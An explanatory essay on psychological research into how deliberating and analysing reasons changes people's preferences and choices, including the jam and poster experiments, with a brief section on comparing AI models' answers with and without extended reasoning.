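# How deliberation changes people's preferences and values, and what that suggests about AI systems that reason at length

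## What does it mean for deliberation to change a preference or a value?

Deliberation is conscious thinking about what to believe, prefer or do, alone or with others, usually in words. Jurors deliberate, as do couples discussing whether to move house and people listing pros and cons. For more than half a century, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how deliberation affects people's choices, attitudes and moral views. In some experiments the people who stopped to think chose worse, in some they became more extreme, and in some they ended up better informed and more moderate. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether reasoning can change what a person fundamentally wants, or only how the person tries to get it. People who study AI have recently become interested in the subject because many AI models now generate long passages of reasoning before they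 answer.

In July 1772 the scientist Joseph Priestley was unsure whether to give up a comfortable life in Leeds to become Lord Shelburne's librarian. Benjamin Franklin wrote to him suggesting that he divide a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, add reasons as they occurred to him over three or four days, and then see where the balance lay. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks retell the story in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, and add that Priestley took almost six months to accept. Franklin admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with algebraic precision, but his method still seems to assume that a person's reasons already have some weight and that the paper only helps to add them up. Much of the research concerns whether that is true. If writing a reason down makes it count for more, then the balance at the end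 partly reflects the method.

### Four ways to change one's mind about a car

Suppose a woman is choosing between two used cars, a coupé and an estate. On Friday she would have bought the coupé. She thinks about it over the weekend, without looking anything up, and on Monday she buys the estate. A preference is a ranking of options, and hers has changed. Anyone could observe the change, because a preference shows in what a person chooses or says they would choose, but it is harder to see why it happened.

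In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) most economists have not gone that far. One objection is that a choice, such as which degree to take, depends both on what a person believes will result and on how she evaluates those results. The same choice can therefore come from different states of mind, and in the car example there are at least four possibilities.

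She may have changed a belief. Over the weekend she worked out that the coupé would cost far more in fuel than she had assumed, but she still wants the same things from a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop the preference once she stops believing it. Such a change usually comes from new information, but it can also come from working out what follows from things one already knows.

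Or she had all the facts straight on Friday and has since come to give more weight to luggage space. Dietrich and List (2009) model this kind of change formally in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*. They treat each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which shape the person's preferences at a given time. When different dimensions become salient, the preferences shift, although the person has learned nothing. Deliberation looks like a very plausible trigger, since thinking about a decision largely consists of bringing its different aspects to mind.

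A third possibility is that only her attitude of the moment changed, perhaps because she was in a passing mood when she bought the estate. An attitude is an overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, usually measured on a rating scale. Psychologists disagree about whether people store attitudes in memory or build them on the spot from whatever comes to mind, including their current mood. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018), in *Attitudes and Attitude Change*, a review of the field, think people most likely do some of both. To the extent that people build attitudes on the spot, a rating can rise and fall within days without any lasting change in the person.

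The deepest change would be in a value, meaning something a person cares about for its own sake, which guides many separate preferences. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) holds that values go beyond particular actions and situations, whereas attitudes usually concern a specific action, object or situation. An account of values written for the European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter to someone at work, in sport, in politics, with family and with strangers. So if the woman bought the estate car because she has come to care about the climate for its own sake, the change ought to show in how she travels on holiday and heats her house, and perhaps in how she votes. If it shows only in her choice of car, it is probably not a change in a value.

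Albarracin and Shavitt define a value more loosely, as an attitude toward an abstract entity, which would let a researcher measure one by asking people to rate "equality" on a scale. The stricter definition rightly requires more evidence, since a person can rate equality highly without letting it guide what they do.

### A simple model: scores and weights

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the first two changes apart. Describe each option by its features. Give each feature a score *s*, for how well the option does on it, and a weight *w*, for how much the feature matters to the person. The evaluation *V* of an option is then the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its feature:

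V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The person prefers the option with the highest total. Changes of belief alter the scores, and re-weighting alters the weights.

Suppose that on Friday the woman gives fuel economy a weight of 0.3, luggage space 0.2 and looks 0.5. The table gives invented scores out of ten for the two cars and for a van she never seriously considered. The last three columns show her evaluations on Friday, after she cuts the coupé's score for fuel economy from 4 to 1, and if she instead leaves every score alone but moves 0.2 of weight from looks to luggage space.

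| | Fuel economy | Luggage space | Looks | Friday | After the change of belief | After the re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupé | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Estate | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Van | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Either change makes her buy the estate, so an observer cannot tell from her purchase which one took place, but can tell from how she now rates the van. A new belief about the coupé leaves her rating of the van unchanged, while giving luggage space more weight raises her rating of every roomy vehicle, enough that she now prefers the van to the coupé. In general, re-weighting a feature changes how a person rates every option that has it, and a change of value would also affect decisions that have nothing to do with cars.

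There is some evidence that this describes real people. Newell and Shanks report studies, one of them their own, in which participants chose between fictional cars and rated how important each feature was to them. Most participants chose the car that scored highest when the researchers summed those ratings, whether they had thought it over, solved anagrams in the meantime or answered at once.

The model also assumes, often falsely, that the worth of one feature does not depend on the others. Luggage space, for example, surely matters more in a car with five seats than in a car with two. A more basic objection is that the weights may not exist before the person decides. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that reasons do not come with weights and that part of deciding is assigning them. Others cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think that people often form an overall preference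 first and explain it feature by feature afterwards, in which case importance ratings may be partly rationalisation. The model is still useful for describing what changed between Friday and Monday, as long as one does not assume that the weights were already in the person's head.

A change in weight can also come from a change in belief. Hardly anyone cares about luggage space for its own sake. If the woman gives it more weight because she has realised that she will soon be driving her father and his wheelchair to hospital, a new belief has changed the weight without changing what she ultimately cares about. Researchers disagree about how many apparent changes of taste are like this. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising could be explained by changes in information, prices and incomes, with preferences staying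 stable. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), accept that some changes come from learning about the world, but argue that sometimes what people want "just changes fundamentally".

This dispute matters for deliberation because of a claim by David Hume, who wrote that reason alone "can never be a motive to any action of the will". Many of Hume's followers conclude that we can criticise a preference by reasoning only when the preference rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. On that view, deliberation could correct the woman's fuel estimate and make her rankings consistent, but it could not show her that she was mistaken about what she cares about for its own sake. If deliberation does change what she cares about in this way, it would have to do so by some other means.

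### How an experiment isolates the effect of thinking

Comparing people who take a long time to choose a car with people who choose quickly would reveal very little about the effect of deliberation, because the slow deciders may care more about cars or may have found the choice harder. Experimenters therefore assign participants to groups at random, so that with enough people the groups differ on average only in what the experimenter has them do.

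The comparison group also needs a task. If its members answer at once, a difference between the groups could come from the delay or the effort of writing. In the best-known experiment on giving reasons, students rated jams, and the control group also wrote down reasons, but for their choice of university major. Nalini Ambady used more comparison groups to study how well people judge teachers from ten-second clips. One group only rated the teachers, another counted backwards in nines from 1,000 while watching, another spent a minute after each clip listing reasons for the rating, and the last sat for a minute before rating. Newell and Shanks report that only the group that listed reasons became less accurate, so the delay probably did not cause the drop.

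A rating taken five minutes after deliberation doesn't show whether a change will last, so the better experiments ask again days or weeks later. Attitude changes can last. Albarracin and Shavitt cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of programmes to reduce risky sexual behaviour, which found that attitudes had shifted about as much after a delay as they had immediately after the programmes. But those programmes gave people something new to think about, so a change produced by thinking alone might not last as well.

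It also helps to record choices as well as ratings, because someone can like a political candidate without voting for them. Participants who have just written out their reasons may also adjust their ratings to look consistent with those reasons. They are probably less likely to do this with a choice that has a real consequence, such as which poster to take home.

It is easier to show that thinking changed a choice than to show that it made the choice better or worse, because the second claim needs a standard. Researchers have used expert ratings and people's own later satisfaction. In many of the car experiments, they decided in advance which car was best, often by treating cupholders as equal in importance to fuel economy. In terms of the model, they imposed their own weights on the participants, so someone who chose a different car may have been following their own preferences accurately.

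A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no relation. Newell and Shanks say that psychologists consider anything above about 0.3 informative. An effect size expresses how big a difference between groups is compared with the ordinary spread among people. The most common one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Albarracin and Shavitt put the typical attitude change from a message or programme at about *d* = 0.22, which they call small. At *d* = 0.24, about 59 per cent of the people who went through a programme have more positive attitudes than the average person who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the programme had no effect. Replication means running a study again with new participants to check the result, and results in this field have often failed to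 replicate. For example, an article in *Science* reported that people distracted by a puzzle chose better cars than people who had thought about the choice, but many other researchers looked for this effect and did not find it.

### Extended reasoning in AI models

Extended reasoning is text that an AI model generates to work through a problem before answering. It does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds. Users can switch it on or off on many models, and Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the feature for one Claude model, stressed that the setting does not switch to a different model. A researcher can therefore put the same question to the same model with and without reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared the two modes in three Claude models and in Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba,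 and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared them using forced choices between two states of the world. The same comparison is not quite possible with a person, who cannot undo having thought. If the model's answers differ, the reasoning may have changed what the model favours, like the car buyer's weights, or it may only have helped the model pursue the same thing more accurately, like her fuel sums.

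A model can still work through a problem at length when its reasoning is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on problems from a mathematics competition. It got 63 per cent right with reasoning on and 24 per cent with it off. But its answers still averaged 4,062 tokens (words or pieces of words) with reasoning off, against 11,394 with it on, so it was still doing a fair amount of working-out. Some newer models have no off switch. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which users cannot disable reasoning. OpenAI likewise does not allow an effort setting of "none" on its GPT-6.2 models, although it still offers it on GPT-6.1 Terra. On models without an off switch, researchers can only compare less reasoning with more.

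## Does analysing one's reasons make choices worse?

By the end of the 1980s, the psychologist Timothy Wilson had grounds to doubt that people can write down their reasons, as Franklin advised, without changing how much each one counts. In several studies, he and various colleagues had asked people to explain why they felt as they did about something, and people's attitudes often moved towards whatever their explanation implied. Psychologists call this procedure "analysing reasons" when people do it before rating or choosing something. The new attitudes might still be better, since they could be more informed and less impulsive, so the next experiments tested whether people who analyse their reasons choose worse.

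### Jams and university courses

In one of two experiments reported in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five brands of strawberry jam. About half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the control group wrote about their majors, and then everyone rated the jams. The researchers had picked jams that ranged from the best to nearly the worst in a ranking of 45. According to JoVE, which publishes filmed laboratory protocols, the ranking came from seven trained tasters working for the magazine *Consumer Reports*.

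The researchers measured each student's agreement with the tasters by correlating the student's ranking of the five jams with the tasters' ranking, then averaged these correlations within each group. A student who ranked the jams exactly as the tasters did would score 1. Swapping the best jam with the third best would lower the score to 0.6, and swapping it with the fourth best would lower it to 0.1. The students who had not analysed their reasons averaged 0.55, which is surprisingly close to the professionals for people with no training in tasting jam. Those who had analysed their reasons averaged 0.11.

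With only five jams, a single student's score means little, because someone who ordered them at random would score 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time. Luck mostly cancels out in an average over about 25 students, and would typically shift the group's score by only about 0.1. So the group that wrote reasons did no better than random ordering might have done, but the gap of 0.44 between the groups is hard to attribute to luck. The psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who have published a protocol for running the experiment as a teaching demonstration, likewise report that the controls' average was reliably above zero and that the other group's was not.

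In the second experiment, 243 students chose among courses they could take the following semester, and Wilson and Schooler judged the choices against students' evaluations of the courses. One group analysed their reasons, a second group rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The choices of both introspecting groups agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons can focus people on a few poor criteria, while rating every attribute can make the options look more alike.

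The scores and weights from the car example show how the options might come to look alike. Suppose a student cares mostly about the teaching and gives it a weight of 0.8, with 0.1 each for the timetable and the reading list. A course that scores 9, 4 and 3 on these features totals 7.9, and one that scores 4, 6 and 5 totals 4.3. If going through the features one by one leads her to weight them equally, the totals become 5.3 and 5.0. The course that suits her still wins, but by so little that a passing remark from a friend could change her mind.

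Rating every attribute is also close to what some psychologists were recommending at the time. Irving Janis and Leon Mann had argued in 1977 that people should always decide analytically and vigilantly, and that those who do not are the most likely to regret their decisions. Wilson and Schooler's results could not really test this claim about regret, because they used other people's opinions as the standard for a good choice. That standard is especially weak for matters of taste. A student who likes the jam that *Consumer Reports* ranked 32nd, and goes on enjoying it, has lost nothing by disagreeing. The standard is somewhat better for courses, since past students know things about the teaching that someone choosing a course does not, but a student may still have good reasons for taking an unpopular course.

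### Posters to take home

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, judged choices by how happy the choosers said they were some weeks later, instead of by expert opinion. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia chose from five posters. Two showed paintings that people had liked in a pretest, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises. The other three were humorous and much less popular: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break".

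Each woman sat about three metres from the posters and filled in a questionnaire alone. Twenty-two of them, the reasons group, wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, with half a page for each answer. The other 21 wrote about why they had chosen their major and university, and what career they planned. The experimenter told the reasons group that they would not have to hand in their answers, and later dropped them in a bin in front of the women. Then all 43 rated the posters from 1 to 9 in private and put their ratings through a slot in a covered box.

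The experimenter then said the study was over and, as a surprise, offered each woman a copy of the poster she liked best. The experimenter left the room while the woman chose. The copies were rolled up in bins with only their blank backs showing, so the experimenter could not tell afterwards which one the woman had taken. The researchers later identified each choice by counting the posters left in each bin.

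| | Van Gogh | Monet | Balloon cartoon | Cat on a rope | Cat at a fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, control group | 6.62 | 7.48 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| Average rating, reasons group | 5.50 | 6.59 | 6.17 | 5.39 | 4.83 |
| Chosen by, control group | 33% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Chosen by, reasons group | 23% | 41% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95 per cent) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 (64 per cent) in the reasons group. Women who had written reasons also rated both paintings about a point lower than the controls did, and all three humorous posters higher. They rated the balloon cartoon above the Van Gogh, but on average they still liked the paintings slightly better than the humorous posters.

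At the end of the semester another experimenter, who did not know which group each woman had been in, phoned them. The average wait was 25 days, excluding the first eight participants, who had taken part a semester earlier and waited about 188 days. The caller reached 40 of the 43 women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it now, and how much money they would want for it. To check that a woman still had her poster, the caller asked her to read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom edge.

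Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale of standard deviations from the overall average. The control group scored 0.26 above the average and the reasons group 0.26 below it. If writing reasons had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Leaving out the eight women with the long wait made almost no difference.

The researchers then checked two other explanations. One was that writing reasons had put the women off posters altogether, so that they were already less pleased on the day. But on the day, the reasons group rated the poster they were about to take at 8.4 on average, against 7.9 among the controls, so their satisfaction must have fallen afterwards. The other was that writing reasons had blurred the women's preferences, as rating every attribute seems to have done in the course experiment. But the gap between a woman's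 highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups. So the reasons group seems to have had preferences as definite as the controls' and to have enjoyed acting on them less. This is surprising because a large body of earlier research had found that people usually come to like an option more once they have chosen it.

### Why reasons might mislead

Wilson and colleagues explain these results by assuming that people's untutored preferences are often fairly good, even though people cannot say exactly what they rest on. In their account, someone asked to explain such a preference writes down reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, which need not be the ones that produced her reaction. In the paper's example, a person likes a Monet painting but, when asked why, can only think to mention that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a rather boring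 subject. She then gives more weight to the features she mentioned and less to the ones she could not name, which changes her attitude. Weeks later, when she has stopped thinking about what she wrote, she goes back to her usual weights but still has the thing she chose using different ones.

In an invented example, a woman compares two posters. Poster A scores 8 for looks and 1 for humour, and poster B scores 3 for looks and 8 for humour. At first she gives looks a weight of 0.8 and humour 0.2, so A is worth 6.6 to her (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1) and B is worth 4.0 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8). Then she has to write half a page about each. She finds it hard to say what makes A beautiful but easy to describe the joke in B, and by the time she finishes, she weights looks at 0.4 and humour at 0.6. A is now worth 3.8 to her and B is worth 6.0.

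| | Weight on looks | Weight on humour | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Just after writing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| A few weeks later | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

A student takes poster B home because she values it at 6.0 that afternoon. By the end of the semester she values it at 4.0, and she would have valued the poster she left behind at 6.6.

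The two posters tie when the weight on looks is 7/12, or about 0.58. A woman whose weight on looks falls only to 0.65 will still choose A, but the value she gives it drops from 6.6 to about 5.6. Something like this may have happened to the 14 women who wrote reasons and still chose a painting.

What the women wrote supports several of these steps. A research assistant sorted their reasons, which came to almost three per poster. The women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Their reasons were more favourable to the humorous posters than to the paintings, yet the control group, drawn from the same students, overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. It seems to be easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than why water lilies are beautiful. The women's ratings closely matched their reasons. The assistant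 scored how much liking each woman's reasons expressed for each poster, and the average correlation between these scores and the woman's ratings was 0.93.

The ratings also fit a change in weights. All three humorous posters gained and both paintings lost, much as every roomy vehicle gained when the car buyer gave luggage space more weight. They don't quite prove that the weights changed, because a woman who has to write about a cartoon looks at it for longer and may find it funnier than she did at first, which in the model would be a change in scores.

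If the harm comes from explaining one's feelings, paying attention to them without explaining them should be harmless. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which doing so did not disrupt people's attitudes. They also expect analysis to be harmless when the plausible reasons are the real ones, as they almost always are when people explain why they like a can opener.

Analysing reasons should also be less likely to change the attitudes of people who know a subject well, because their beliefs about it tend to point the same way, so whichever ones come to mind imply the attitude they already had. In 1989 Wilson and two colleagues had found that analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. In the poster study, among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who wrote reasons rated the paintings at 5.56 and the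 humorous posters at 6.08, against 7.39 and 3.63 for the controls. Among women who had taken more courses the differences were small, with ratings of 6.50 and 4.97 for those who wrote reasons, against 6.25 and 4.17 for the controls. The account predicts this pattern, but the study had data on art courses for only 35 women, and the difference in effect between the two groups was not statistically reliable. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

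The last step, the return of the old weights, has the least direct support. The researchers didn't measure what the women thought of the posters before they wrote, so they inferred the women's first reactions from the control group. They also didn't ask the women to rate all five posters again at the end of the semester, which would have shown whether their old ranking had come back. The researchers know only that the women were less pleased with the poster they had. Wilson and colleagues say future research needs to test this part of the explanation more directly.

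Women who wrote reasons but took a painting were less satisfied than the controls who took one, averaging −0.10 against 0.23 on the satisfaction scale. This does not fit the explanation well. If the women's regret came from choosing a humorous poster and then going back to preferring paintings, those who took a painting should have been as happy as the controls, and Wilson and colleagues say there is no reason to expect them to be unhappy. The six women the caller reached who had written reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but most of the gap between the women who wrote reasons and the controls remains among those who took paintings. Perhaps writing reasons had moved some women from one painting to the other, or perhaps, having listed a painting's faults, they went on seeing them. The women sorted themselves into these subgroups by their choices, and one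 subgroup (controls with a humorous poster) had a single member, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that something besides the return of their old weights made the women dissatisfied.

### How strong is the evidence?

Ben Newell and David Shanks think people have drawn too much from the jam study. In the MIT Press Reader, they point out that the students' ratings agreed closely with the reasons they gave. A student who wrote that she liked a jam's fruitiness, for example, also gave that jam a high rating. Newell and Shanks take this to mean that the students knew the immediate basis of their ratings, even if it differed from the experts'. They add that the students may have made the two match on purpose, in case someone checked.

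Wilson's account predicts the close match, so the match does not count against it. Deliberate matching would be a problem, but the experimenters took precautions against it. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's version of the procedure, the first experimenter throws the reasons away, and a second, who does not know which students wrote reasons, has the students put their ratings into a covered box. In the poster study, the women chose alone. A woman might still have taken the cat poster to seem consistent to herself, but in that case writing reasons did change her choice.

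Newell and Shanks's other main objection is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them. By then they may have mixed up the tastes, and a student who could no longer recall the first jam clearly might have relied on something easy to remember, such as how lumpy it was. Wilson and Schooler mention in a footnote that five participants in an early version wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and that these participants agreed better with the experts. Newell and Shanks rightly call this only suggestive, because there were so few of them. The objection is a good one against the jam study but much weaker against the poster study, where the women sat in front of the posters as they wrote.

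Newell and Shanks also suggest that the controls, who agreed with the experts fairly well, may have reached their ratings in a similar way, by tasting and evaluating. Nothing stopped them from thinking consciously about the jams as they ate. If so, the experiment compared people who had to explain their preferences in writing with people who could think about them however they liked, and it is weak evidence on whether the unconscious mind makes better choices. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making", which leaves room for the many tasks in which analysis helps.

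The small samples are probably a bigger problem than any of these objections. Eight women in the reasons group chose a humorous poster, compared with one in the control group. By the paper's statistical test, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, below the conventional threshold of 5 per cent. If one of those eight had chosen a painting instead, the figure would have been about 6 per cent.

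The satisfaction result has a related weakness. The difference between the groups has an effect size of about *d* = 0.73, more than three times the typical figure Albarracin and Shavitt give for attitude change. With 20 women in each group, the difference had to be at least about 0.64 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. So if the true effect were half the reported size, the experiment could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it. The course experiment had far more participants, but it judged choices by other people's evaluations.

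The choice of posters also matters. The researchers picked two that students liked and three that students did not, and the unpopular ones turned out to be easier to praise in words. If the most popular poster had also been the easiest to praise, writing reasons should have led more women to choose it. On Wilson's own account, then, analysing reasons pushes people towards whatever is easy to defend, and whether that makes their choices worse depends on the options they have.

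Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam, course or poster experiment, successful or failed. This is surprising, because the experiments are famous and a jam tasting is inexpensive to run. FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications that covers more than 4,400 original findings, according to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*. The atlas's page for *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, which published the poster study, lists 24 studies but not that one. Nalini Ambady's experiment, in which listing reasons made people worse at judging teachers, gives the results some indirect support.

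In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found a related effect. They showed people a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber in words were 25 per cent worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who listed American states and their capitals. Many laboratories replicated the effect in a joint *Registered Replication Report* (2014), following a plan fixed in advance. People who described the robber right after the video were only 4 per cent less likely to identify him, but those who described him 20 minutes later were 16 per cent less likely. Recognising a face is a different task from choosing a poster, so this is only a rough guide. But if the effect of analysing reasons behaves similarly, a large replication would probably find a real effect that is smaller than in the original experiments and depends on when people write.

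## When does thinking longer help a choice, and when does it hurt?

The students in the jam and poster experiments had to explain their tastes, which is unusually hard to do. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested a task of that kind and one that rewards working things out. In the first, participants judged how much people would like various advertisements. In the second, they estimated facts that few people know exactly, such as the length of the Amazon. One group just answered, and the other had to give reasons. Giving reasons made the advertisement judgements worse and the factual estimates better.

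Writing down reasons could help with estimating the length of the Amazon. Someone whose first guess is 3,000 kilometres might note that the river rises in the Andes, near the Pacific, and flows into the Atlantic, and then raise the guess. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, a review of studies that compare intuition with analysis, the psychologist Robin Hogarth (2002) thinks that predicting how much other people will like an advertisement is different because nobody knows which variables matter or how to combine them. A person's own liking for the advertisement is probably a better guide than analysis.

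The same pattern has turned up with professionals. Hogarth describes a 1987 study by Kenneth Hammond and colleagues in which highway engineers tended to judge the safety of roads more accurately when their way of thinking suited the task. But McMackin and Slovic used only one task of each kind, and the two tasks differ in several ways, so their experiment alone can't show which difference mattered.

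### People who know the subject

Analysis might mislead beginners and help knowledgeable people. In a 1989 study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, only people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes, which partly supports this idea. Hogarth interprets the result slightly differently, as evidence that people who are aware of where a preference came from are less likely to change it by thinking about reasons. But a stable attitude may still be a bad one, so this research can't show whether the well-informed people judged well.

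Predictions about sport are easier to check. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the US college championship, in 1995 and 1996. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on tournament prediction contests, one group listed three reasons for each prediction, and the other was told to go with their gut feeling and avoid long analysis. The people who listed reasons picked 65.2 per cent of the winners, and those who went with their gut picked 70.4 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a game in a round of eight. Someone who followed the betting market would have picked 78.1 per cent.

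Halberstadt and Levine suggest that listing reasons brings particular facts to mind, which then override the base rate, meaning how often a team with that record usually wins. As a hypothetical example, suppose favourites win 75 per cent of games, so a fan who always picks the favourite is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in one game out of five she thinks of a reason to pick the underdog, such as a rival player's sore knee, and that these reasons have no bearing on who wins. She is then right in 75 per cent of the games where she picks the favourite and 25 per cent of the rest, which makes 65 per cent overall.

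Tina Kiesler and colleagues (2001) found something similar when they gave people a 25-question test of basketball knowledge before asking them to predict games. Accuracy rose with knowledge up to a point and then fell, and the most knowledgeable people did worst. From the reasons people gave, the researchers concluded that the experts relied too often on their specific knowledge. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown studied 150 people who forecast the scores of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season. When people revised a forecast before the match, the revision tended to be worse than the original, and they generally changed the number of goals by too much. The forecasters chose when to revise, so they may have done so mainly when a match was hard to predict.

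Knowledge protects political attitudes but not basketball predictions, perhaps because a well-informed voter's beliefs mostly support the same conclusion, as Wilson argued, whereas a basketball fan knows plenty of facts in favour of each team, and any three of them could favour the wrong winner.

In medicine, expertise seems to make thinking more useful. Mamede and colleagues (2010) had physicians and medical students diagnose complex cases, either after thinking about them or after a distracting task. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) reports that the physicians made better diagnoses after thinking, while the students did about equally well either way. Presumably the physicians had learned ways of working through a difficult case that the students had not.

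### Ratings that change within the hour

A person can also judge less consistently after deliberating, even if she is no less accurate on average. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports four experiments in which one group was asked to think hard and find clear reasons before rating each item, and another to rate on first impressions. Everyone rated the items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, by marking a line with no numbers on it. The researchers mixed in other items so that people would not remember their earlier marks. They scored the marks on a 50-point range and measured inconsistency as the average gap between a person's two ratings of the same item.

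| Items | Participants | Gap after deliberating | Gap on first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jelly bean flavours | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

A third group in the jelly bean experiment got no instructions about how to decide. Their average gap was 3.44, close to the first-impression group's, which suggests that deliberation caused the difference. Half of the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. The people who deliberated were no better at telling good from bad, so they lost consistency without gaining accuracy.

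Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think deliberation makes people weight an object's features inconsistently. Suppose an apartment scores 9 for rent, 3 for size and 4 for location. Someone who weights these at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 values it at 6.2. If she thinks more about size an hour later, and the weights on rent and size swap, she values the same apartment at 5.0. Inconsistent weighting is different from bad weighting. A person who judged apartments only by the number of kitchen sockets would weight features badly but rate each apartment the same every time.

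If the problem is how people weigh features, deliberation should do less harm when there are few of them, and it did no harm with the three-feature apartments. In a fifth experiment, all 93 participants deliberated about Chinese characters. The average gap was 5.61 for those who judged only symmetry, 6.83 for those who deliberated as they liked, and 7.25 for those who had to consider five features.

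These results call for caution because hardly anyone deliberated for long. With the characters, the deliberators took 4.6 seconds per item in the first session, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. With the apartments, they took less than a second longer than the others. Someone who spends a few seconds looking for a reason may well give a less stable rating, but this is weak evidence about the effects of deliberating for Franklin's three or four days.

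The other reason is that the main results of all five experiments fall close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If deliberation had no effect, each would arise by chance about 3 to 6 times in a hundred, and the threshold is 5. Five small experiments on a real effect would normally give some much clearer results and perhaps an outright failure. So many borderline results can be a sign that researchers reported the analyses or experiments that worked and left out others, although they can also happen by luck.

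### The claim that distraction beats thinking

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) proposed that people go on thinking about a decision unconsciously while they do something else, and that this unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought. On this theory, conscious thought works well for simple choices, such as which towels to buy, but someone choosing a car or a house should take in the information, do something else for a while and then go with the option that feels best.

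The main evidence came from *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, *Science*, 2006). Participants read about four fictional cars, each with twelve features, one feature at a time. One car had nine good features, two had six and one had three. For the next four minutes, some participants thought about the cars and others solved anagrams. Of those who solved anagrams, 60 per cent chose the car with nine good features, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought, the rate expected from random guessing. Each group had only 20 people, so these percentages represent 12 people and 5 people.

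Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making*, pointed out that the car experiment had no group that chose immediately, so it could not show whether unconscious thought had helped the distracted people or four minutes of compulsory thinking had hurt the others. Payne and colleagues (2008) tested the second possibility by letting some people think for as long as they wished. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, summarise the results. Participants chose among four lotteries, and the best choice was the one with the highest expected value, or average payout over many plays. In one version, people who thought for as long as they liked did as well as distracted people, and both did better than people who had to think for a fixed time. In a second version, where the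 lottery most likely to pay something did not have the highest expected value, the people who set their own pace did best.

Thorsteinson and Withrow's own experiments found no reliable advantage for distraction. In the first, 153 students read 15 facts about each of four apartments. Some then rated the apartments at once, some thought for four minutes, some spent four minutes listing reasons and some did a distracting memory test. All four groups gave similar ratings, so listing reasons did no detectable harm. Wilson would probably not have expected harm here, since the facts were already in words. In the second experiment, people with a memory aid, which Franklin had in his sheet of paper, chose better than people who had to think without one. This suggests that the thinkers in the car experiment had trouble partly because they were trying to recall 48 facts.

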